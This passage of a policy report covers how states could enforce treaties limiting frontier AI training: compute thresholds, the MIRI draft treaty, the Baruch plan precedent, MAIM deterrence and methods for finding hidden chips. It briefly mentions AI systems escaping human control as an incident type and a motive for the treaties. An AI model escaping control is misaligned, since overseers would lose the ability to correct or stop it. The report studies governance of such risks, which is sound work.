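# Enforcing international agreements on frontier AI: pledged collective action, sovereignty, and alliances that change purpose

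## What a treaty on frontier AI would have to enforce

An international agreement on frontier AI is a treaty in which states promise to limit the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They might limit how large a system anyone within their borders may build, or what people may do with a system once it exists. Researchers have published several drafts since 2023, but no government has signed one. Most of the drafters worry that developers may build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it.

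Enforcement is the part of a treaty that deals with a state that breaks its promise. Police and courts enforce the law inside a country, but no similar body has authority over states, so the drafters of AI treaties rely on inspections, sanctions and promises by the members to act together against a violator. How well these tools can work depends a good deal on what the treaty forbids, because outsiders can check some activities far more easily than others.

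### Training, chips and deployment

A frontier model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and run a program that feeds the model text and other data, measures how badly it predicts them, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the model's behaviour emerges from this process, which sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and is not written by hand. Developers then usually add a shorter round of post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or to work through hard problems.

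Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that the chips carry out. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each weight and each fragment of text, or token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

By this rule, a developer who trains a model of 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An ordinary computer would take far too long, so developers wire together thousands of specialised chips and run them for weeks or months. This dependence on chips makes it possible to control training. Unlike code or ideas, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, chips are physical objects that are expensive and very hard to make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit where Scher and his co-authors work, stresses how few firms make them. According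 to its *Summary* of the proposal, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A monitor with access to those three companies could follow most new chips from the factory to the data centre.

The bottleneck may not last. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the NVIDIA chips it may legally buy because its firms were trying to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He judged those firms to be "probably many years behind", though he was defending American export controls at the time, which gave him a reason to think so. President Trump was less sure that the controls would hold China back. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," he told reporters, according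 to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Scher and colleagues list looser supply chains among the developments that could rule out a robust monitoring system, and they want governments to have their measures ready before that happens.

Once training ends, the developer deploys the model, running it to answer questions or carry out tasks, which engineers call inference. A rule on deployment might require safety tests before release or forbid certain uses, but the dangerous model still exists. Thieves can copy the weights, and a government can keep using the model in secret. A rule on training prevents the model from being built, and it applies at the stage when a developer most needs a large number of chips working together. It also blocks models that would have been harmless and useful, a drawback that Scher and colleagues concede. Since the same chips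 can do both training and inference, an inspector who finds a full data centre learns little until she knows which of the two they are being used for.

### Why states have to police one another

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that consent to it, a rule codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state usually consents by having a representative sign the treaty and its national authorities later ratify it. A state that had not consented to an AI treaty could lawfully go on training frontier models, however many others had joined.

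That is a problem for a ban on a technology that several countries can build. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These rough estimates are for reaching the 2025 frontier, which may be far short of superintelligence. Still, the risk of others catching up is why the drafters want to pressure states that stay out as well as members that cheat.

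Consent also limits what can happen to a member that breaks the treaty. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto such measures. In practice, a breach has consequences only when other states choose to impose them.

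### The four steps of enforcement

To enforce a treaty, its members need a rule, a way to detect possible breaches, a finding that a breach occurred, and a response.

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and one member's intelligence agency notices a warehouse in another member state drawing as much electricity as a small town. The rule is clear because it is a number, but the electricity use doesn't prove a violation, since the chips might be running an existing model for paying customers. Inspectors would have to get in to find out, and the owner might have honest as well as dishonest reasons for keeping them out. Even with the computer logs, somebody must decide whether the run exceeded the limit, and the accused government will probably deny that it did. If the finding goes against that government, the other members must impose a penalty that outweighs what it hoped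 to gain from cheating, even though sanctions usually hurt the states that impose them too.

A weak step in enforcement undermines the others. Inspectors cannot measure compliance with a vague rule, and if the members establish a breach and then do nothing, the next violator learns that cheating carries little penalty. Enforcement also has to be fast, because a large training run can finish in months, and a finding that takes a year may come after the model exists.

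### The MIRI draft

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed public draft in November 2025. The institute believes that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely result. Scher and colleagues accept that other experts put the danger lower, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, for decades if necessary. The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would share control of its governing council, and other states would join over time. Its main limits are these:

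- No party may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so.
- A developer who plans a run between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP must report its code, data and expected size, and must obtain approval. Monitors follow the run and can pause it.
- Post-training may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- The owner of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must keep it in a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

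The cluster limit supports the training limits, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If each of 16 chips achieves half that rate in practice, the cluster completes about 7 × 10^20 operations a day. It would need roughly four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is too long to be of much use. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so some runs that ought to be reported could escape notice in small, unmonitored clusters. Linking a hundred such clusters over a network would be a more serious evasion, and could reach 10^24 FLOP in the same two weeks if the links worked perfectly. They would not today, which is presumably why the draft also restricts research into distributed training.

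Developers had already trained models above the Strict Threshold when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI adds that by 2025 developers had trained some 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the agreement, people could keep using these models, but nobody could train another of that size. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could do enormous harm.

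A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict over time. As algorithms and data improve, developers get more capable models from the same amount of computation, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 2030 could produce a far stronger model than the same run in 2025. The draft treaty would therefore let officials revise the thresholds, and would restrict research that could make training much more efficient or undermine verification. The research restrictions are harder to police because a few researchers can work out a better algorithm with very little equipment, whereas a data centre needs a building and a power supply. The proposed checks on research, which include interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, could hardly give as much assurance as counting chips.

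Five of the draft's fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, deal with detection. They set out how the parties would gather and monitor chips, monitor the factories that make them, verify how the chips are used, check on research and pool intelligence. One article covers disputes and findings of breach, and another, Article XII, covers the response. Under Article XII, parties may, but need not, take Protective Actions against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence. These range from trade restrictions and visa bans to cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved as a last resort. Because action is optional, a state that broke the agreement would have to guess whether anyone would respond. Article I likewise does not require members to enforce the ban on non-parties themselves, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

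### The 2023 compute-cap treaty

Two years earlier, Miotti (2023), working with Akash Wasil, proposed a much shorter text with the same central number in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The differences show how much thinking about enforcement had changed by 2025.

| | Compute-cap treaty (2023) | MIRI draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | AI systems above 10^24 FLOP | New training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 |
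| Regulated band | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, under national rules | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, with international approval and monitoring |
| Activities covered by the main limit | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use | Training |
| Chips | States report large concentrations themselves | Monitored facilities for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Disputes | Negotiation or other peaceful means | Five days to answer an inquiry; the governing council may arbitrate |
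| Response to a breach | No specified penalty | Optional measures, from sanctions to force |

The 2023 ban is broader than the later one. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a party to the earlier treaty would have had to outlaw a product that its citizens were using every day. The MIRI team avoided that dispute by leaving existing models out of its ban. Powerful models therefore stay in circulation and developers can keep improving them, which helps to explain the separate limit on post-training.

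The earlier text's enforcement provisions are mostly statements of intent. Each party promises to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty and to negotiate in good faith for an international agency that would verify compliance. Miotti also proposed a hotline for leaders to warn one another of AI dangers, and regular tests of emergency plans to show that a government could stop a training run before or immediately after it crossed the threshold. Of the provisions in both drafts, the hotline is the closest to anything governments have since agreed to.

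### Where diplomacy stands in late November 2026

No binding treaty limits the training of frontier models. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement under which the companies promise internal controls and accept outside auditors. A company that ignores the accord breaks no law and faces no set penalty. No other state has joined it, so it is not a treaty and gives Beijing no assurance that it could hold Washington to.

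At a summit in Washington that same month, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had already chaired a first round in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides later confirmed 27 November for the second. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that round as forthcoming. It is unconfirmed whether the officials met as scheduled.

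Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the preceding week, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump came home announcing "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ found no details of their content, timing or application. He had just told the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xi, by contrast, was calling for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

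Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. That leaves no means of detecting a breach, let alone of establishing or punishing one.

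The agenda for the dialogue is also modest, covering accidents and deployment but not limits on training. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which cites a person on the Chinese negotiating side, lists three subjects: a shared grading of risks, a procedure for reporting incidents such as a model that escapes control, and the inclusion of more countries in the discussion. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release.

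Even incident reporting would need some of the mechanisms of a treaty. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Yuyuan Tantian goes further and wants consequences for a side that fails to report. If the negotiators took that up, they would work through all four steps of enforcement on a small and fairly safe subject, which might be useful practice.

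MIRI expects governments to approach a treaty in stages. They would first promise jointly not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. The September channel resembles those in the second stage, although its announced terms do not include notice of training runs. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, suspects that the process may stall there. He said the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. MIRI answers such doubts by arguing that political will often looks absent until a crisis or near miss produces it. Crises have produced it before, but a drafter cannot plan on one doing so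 again.

Outside the bilateral talks, political leaders have called for an international AI agency. Miotti recalls that UN Secretary-General António Guterres already supported one in 2023, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Governments are due to meet at an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, where supporters of an agency could argue for one again.

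## Choosing who enforces the agreement

Governments that call for an international AI agency have mostly not said how it would respond to violations. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration at the UN General Assembly that AI must stay under human control, and more than 30 countries backed it. According to *Look to the Skies*, they want governments to explore whether the world needs a new institution for this. Such a body might own the most powerful computers, inspect other parties' computers, or just pass warnings between governments. The United States has ruled out the strongest version. At the Security Council, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The column also notes that neither the United States nor China signed a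 call by twenty countries and the European Union for human control of AI, possibly under a global oversight body.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three approaches to governing advanced AI: a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime, and an international monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. A drafter still has to choose, and can ask the same four questions about any design: who decides that a state has broken the rules, who acts against it, who can block that action, and what happens when the violator is the strongest member. The last question matters more for AI than for most subjects of arms control, because the strongest members are the best able to build what the treaty forbids.

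### A central authority that holds the dangerous assets

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission. The plan adapted the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, had written that spring. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining. National governments would still do safer work, such as research with small quantities of material, under licence from the authority.

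The report argued for ownership because inspection was unlikely to work alone. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make explosive for bombs, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to guess what its owner intended. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, finding a national one would itself prove a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil.

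Baruch added punishment. The Security Council would deal with violators, and its permanent members would give up their veto on this one subject. He said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". A majority would decide, the authority would run the plants, and the members would carry out the penalties, on paper even against the United States or the Soviet Union. Dean Acheson, whose name was on the earlier report, thought giving up the veto added nothing, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rule was.

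The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within a week with a proposal that states first ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was running, while the Soviet Union opened its mines and gave up its own bomb project. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in the UN of 1946, where the United States had far more allies, so it regarded the veto as its main protection. It also objected to a foreign body owning and inspecting part of its industry. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so perhaps no version of the plan would have satisfied him. The commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect.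 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Any attempt to put frontier computing under international ownership would revive the quarrel over who gives up what first. A country in the lead wants to see the controls working before it hands over its chips, while a country behind wants the leader to stop first. A halt to training may be easier to arrange than disarmament was, since both sides can stop on the same day and restart if the deal collapses. Ownership is harder to arrange, because an authority that took over the world's largest data centres would also take over machines that companies and hospitals depend on. *Look to the Skies* points out that governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI is already part of daily life, much like aviation.

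The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a proposal from 2026, returns to central control but gives each state a way to act against the central body. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier computing power into a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. It would borrow its early decision procedures from the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, whose High Authority could bind six governments by majority vote within its field. The organisation could cut off a developer's access to chips and models if the developer went beyond the agreed limits. Member states could monitor the facilities themselves and would share control of off-switches. In an extreme case, a state could intervene alone.

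The designers duplicate these powers because they fear the organisation as well as its members. A body that controls most of the world's frontier computing could become tyrannical, or one government could capture it. Under MSADS, a captured organisation could not protect a violator, because other states would still have their switches. But MSADS also lets many governments shut down machines that everyone uses, and one of them might threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. The proposal tries to limit this danger with graduated measures. A host government that seized a facility might still disconnect the switches before anyone used them, leaving the other states with only force to stop it.

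The case for concentrating chips rests largely on how quickly the computing power that other arrangements leave uncontrolled might become dangerous. The MSADS proposal estimates that better training methods and better post-training each triple what developers can get from the same hardware every year, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. On that estimate, a developer with a twentieth of today's computing power could do as much with it about 16 months from now as today's whole stock can do now. But MSADS would gather only "most" frontier compute, so the compute it left out would grow more dangerous at the same rate.

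The path to such an arrangement is also uncertain. The designers expect France, Britain and other states without leading AI companies to start an open coalition and announce in advance, in partly ambiguous terms, when they would intervene against a dangerous project. These states would be threatening countries that own far more frontier computing than they do.

### A coalition whose members do the enforcing

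The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues centralises enforcement much less. Members keep their own intelligence services, inspectors and means of punishment, and a small central staff coordinates them. The precedent is the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side checked the other's compliance.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the coalition. The council sets policy, adopts and funds the budget, and appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once. The technical body keeps the chip register and a list of permitted training methods, and proposes changes to the technical rules. The council can act only with every member's consent, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that the coalition could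 change its rules quickly, and they take no position on who should join later.

A consensus rule protects whichever side prefers that nothing happen, and who that is depends on the subject:

- **Training runs in the monitored band.** Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve in writing before a run starts. If they disagree, the developer cannot train the model.
- **Pauses.** As the text stands, the country whose company is doing the training could apparently veto an order to pause it.
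- **Emergency changes to the limits.** The Director-General can lower a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.
- **Challenge inspections.** The council must approve them, so a suspected member can refuse its consent.

The rule is strictest before training begins and weakest once one of the two leading powers is under suspicion. Scher and colleagues compare their council with the board of governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the resemblance is limited because that board has 35 members and decides by majority vote, so a single government cannot block a decision.

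The veto does not cover the Protective Actions of Article XII, so if the United States broke the agreement, China could impose sanctions without American consent. China's success would depend on how much it could harm the American economy or the project itself. A smaller member could do less harm and has no vote on the council. The council may invite such states to its deliberations and show them sensitive information, but this at most lets them express their views. If the United States and China agreed to relax the limits, nobody else could stop them.

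Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is an awkward case because China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues would treat it as the nuclear regime does. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Whether a coalition needs strong penalties

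The MIRI coalition could hold with such a weak centre only if its two leading members mostly wanted to comply. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, contend that they should, because mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. A small game with invented numbers shows what would have to be true. Each figure is the value of an outcome to one of the two states:

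| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p > 2 + p, or when p is above two thirds. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Both states prefer restraint to a race, but each will race if it doubts the other enough. Inspections help by raising p, and if they raise it far enough, the treaty hardly needs penalties.

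Now suppose that racing while the rival holds back is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone no longer help, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gains 1 by cheating. To deter cheating, the expected penalty must exceed that gain. If inspectors catch a cheat only half the time, the penalty must be more than 2.

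Much therefore depends on what leaders think they would win. A government that expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control will see little value in building it first, but one that expects to control it may see a chance of lasting military superiority. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about the risks to agree to a halt. Martin and Kelly may still be right about the two states' interests, but their argument can guide the states' behaviour only once the leaders see their interests that way.

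*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) presents the institutional half of their proposal, which concerns assurance. It holds that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that permit verification, reporting and independent audits. Because it includes deployment, this is wider than the main limits in the MIRI draft, and independent auditors might be more believable than a rival government's inspectors. In the game, credible audits raise p. But audits don't punish anyone, so a coalition that relied on them would still need members willing to act on a bad report, and an agreement on who could suppress one.

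### An agency backed by control of chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes access to chips the main means of enforcement. A government that refuses an audit still needs them. Belfield starts with national regulation, under which a company that evades the rules could lose permission to accumulate chips. He then adds three international institutions and describes how each could grow in stages.

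An International AI Agency would promote research, share its benefits, and check whether national regulators meet common standards. It would begin with joint tests of frontier models, expand through the existing network of government AI safety institutes and the AI summits, and try inspecting data centres only in its last phase. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only states with a certified regulator to import the most advanced chips. Members would first register every such chip under a unique identity, then conduct random audits, and later build monitoring features into the chips. The third institution is an AI project that the United States would run with its allies and with companies. It would start as a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and absorb the remaining private projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

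In this design, the agency decides whether a country qualifies, and the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines enforce its decision by refusing to sell to those that don't. Belfield has good reason to choose this point of control, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59. A supplier that kept selling to a violator could defeat the agency's decision, but with so few suppliers, the others would know which one was responsible.

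If the United States were the violator, the Netherlands could withhold machines and Taiwan could withhold new chips. But both depend on American protection or goodwill, and American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. A design that leaves agreements with adversaries until last also gives China years to build its own supply chain, and a strong reason to do so. Belfield accepts that these institutions may take decades, as the nuclear ones did. He also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computation, and says his scenarios would be much less motivating if better algorithms or distributed training changed that.

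### Deterrence without a treaty

Every design so far requires governments to sign an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to restrain one another even without one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI system capable of dominating it, and that a government that foresaw this would have little reason to try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. They present MAIM largely as a description of the situation states are already in.

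The threatened state would move up an escalation ladder. It would begin with espionage, to learn how far the rival had got. It would then turn to covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker might corrupt a training run so that it fails for no obvious reason. The next step would be open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. Missile strikes on the same targets would come after that, and would on their face breach the UN Charter. The top step would be threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain their ladders to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centres away from cities. In a more settled form of the regime, states would deliberately keep their AI facilities vulnerable and might share off-switches, which would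 let them all advance at a similar pace.

Under MAIM, each state decides and acts on its own, and no council can block it, although the target can defend itself or threaten to retaliate. MAIM is designed for a violation by a great power, the case the MIRI council handles worst. But only a few states have the intelligence services and weapons to take part, and the others have to live with the consequences of decisions they have no say in.

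Critics doubt that states could observe rival AI projects well enough. Photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing, and they can't reveal a new algorithm. The MSADS proposal adds that MAIM assumes a few large clusters, while developers are learning to spread training across sites and to get more from models after training. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replies that rivals don't need certainty. It argues that frontier projects involve thousands of people, enormous power supplies and companies with poor security, so a capable intelligence service will learn a good deal, and the chance of exposure may be enough to deter. This argument is fairly persuasive for giant data centres but much less so for a small team with a better algorithm.

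Another objection is that the trigger for an attack would be hard to identify. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND questioned the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a state would attack because a rival had made progress in research. Defenders of MAIM propose drawing the line where AI systems improve AI with little human involvement, and note that deterrence has worked before with vague lines. But companies hand research over to their systems gradually, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether one of them had crossed the line.

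Another objection is that the victim of an attack could rebuild, perhaps underground, and might strike back. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that a fortified site takes years to build and is exposed during that time, and that the lower rungs of the ladder give both sides a chance to stop. They also think that a state facing permanent domination would take large risks in any case, so it is better to make its threats predictable. That may well be true of a state that believes domination is near, but it doesn't make a false alarm any less dangerous.

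Even a stable standoff would not end all competition. The MSADS proposal argues that states with equal AI could race to automate their factories and armies, since whoever did so fastest would pull ahead.

### Conditions that favour each design

Central ownership suits a technology that can be confined to a few facilities and that the leading country is willing to share while it still leads. It also requires members to trust the majority that will outvote them. Cost could push governments toward central ownership. Belfield projects that a frontier training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, which would make a joint project attractive to all but the richest states. The political conditions are missing for now, as Kratsios made plain, and the United States has little reason to give up an advantage it believes it can keep.

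A coalition of enforcing members needs two leading powers that can monitor and hurt each other and that both prefer restraint to a race. The rest of the world must also depend on them for chips or trade, because the coalition has to be able to stop developers outside it. In late 2026 the two powers depend on each other to a fair degree, but they do not both prefer restraint. The arrangement would be at risk if a third power could make its own advanced chips, or if one of the two came to believe that the other could no longer retaliate.

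Chip controls can start earlier because the suppliers don't have to wait for a rival to sign the agreement. They work best against countries that cannot replace the imports, and become less effective as China's chip industry catches up.

MAIM requires the least agreement, so it is the most likely arrangement if talks fail. It is least dangerous when the projects are few and easy to detect, the likely saboteurs can damage them without killing many people, and the governments can still talk to one another during a crisis. A treaty could create some of these conditions. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a limited number of declared sites, partly so that other states could disable them more easily. They expect a credible threat to do so to discourage states from rushing to build superintelligence. Their coalition would therefore include a version of MAIM, with inspectors to reduce mistakes.

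Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a variety of policies would give a high return whichever regime prevailed. A registry of advanced chips looks like one of them, since anyone who wants to own, inspect or sabotage the chips needs to know where they are. But the registry would also be a list of targets, so a government that expects sabotage will hesitate to fill it in honestly unless it gets something in exchange.

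## Establishing that a violation has occurred

A chip registry contains only what governments and companies have declared. To catch a member that cheats, the others must find what it left out and then agree on what they have found. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied detection in *How to Catch a GPU*, comparing eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and asking at what facility size each method stops working.

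### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the rule that any set of chips large enough to break the agreement must be monitored. An enforcer then has three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, getting every new chip to a monitored site, and finding chips that are already hidden. They judge that existing methods could deal with the first two, at least technically, but expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

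At a monitored site, inspectors can work beside the machines. Tamper-proof cameras film the racks, and meters record electricity and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun work that the operator has declared, to see whether they get the same result. If doubts remain, they can have the chips switched off and check that the chips stay off. A lower compute threshold makes this monitoring more expensive, but it still works because inspectors monitor each chip individually.

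In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) place less trust in technical instruments. They describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect states could get round the first three until engineers solve several open problems, such as how to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Until then, a careful inspector would have to rely mostly on information from people and on switching off the power.

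Monitors can track new chips because production depends on a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and the only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). If tracking failed, members could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that any such factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. However, they assume that each government enforces the rules honestly at home. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. That question matters a good deal if China comes to make most of its own chips.

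Hidden chips are harder to deal with because smaller data centres have fewer visible signs. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of electricity and turns it into heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

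Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in his sample and none below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit for satellite detection on that analysis alone, so the limit is approximate. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites with sharper images and other sources.

Electricity records have a similar limit. AI data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a test wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent sites, it would produce about 10 false alarms among 1,000 large data centres, which inspectors could check, and about 200 among 20,000 smaller ones. The MIRI draft allows 20 challenge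 inspections a year in any one country, so if a third of those 200 sites were in one country, inspectors would need more than three years to visit them all.

Sales records are better evidence of who owns chips than of where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That figure is a very high upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals its chips,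 although the larger sites would be difficult to hide.

Scher and colleagues propose a demanding timetable for registering clusters. Members would register those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest, down to 16, within two years. They concede that clusters below 100 may be difficult to find. For these they rely less on satellites than on sales records, employees who come forward, and police work against smugglers. The draft provides for asylum or similar protection for whistleblowers and their families, and makes retaliation against them a violation in itself.

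Large projects involve many people who might report a violation. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, lists 199 authors. But Baker and colleagues point out that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they feel. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by picking a small team of military engineers who believe they are defending their country.

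AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more hopeful. It argues that on-site inspectors could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That may well be right for known laboratories and data centres, but inspectors can't be posted at a secret facility they haven't found.

The draft makes a violation easier to prove once somebody has found the site. An undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is illegal, whatever the chips are doing. Deliberate concealment from satellites is also a breach. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the members are to assume that it was trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore have to show that the chips were there or that the run was too large, but not what the developer intended.

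### Limits that weaken with time

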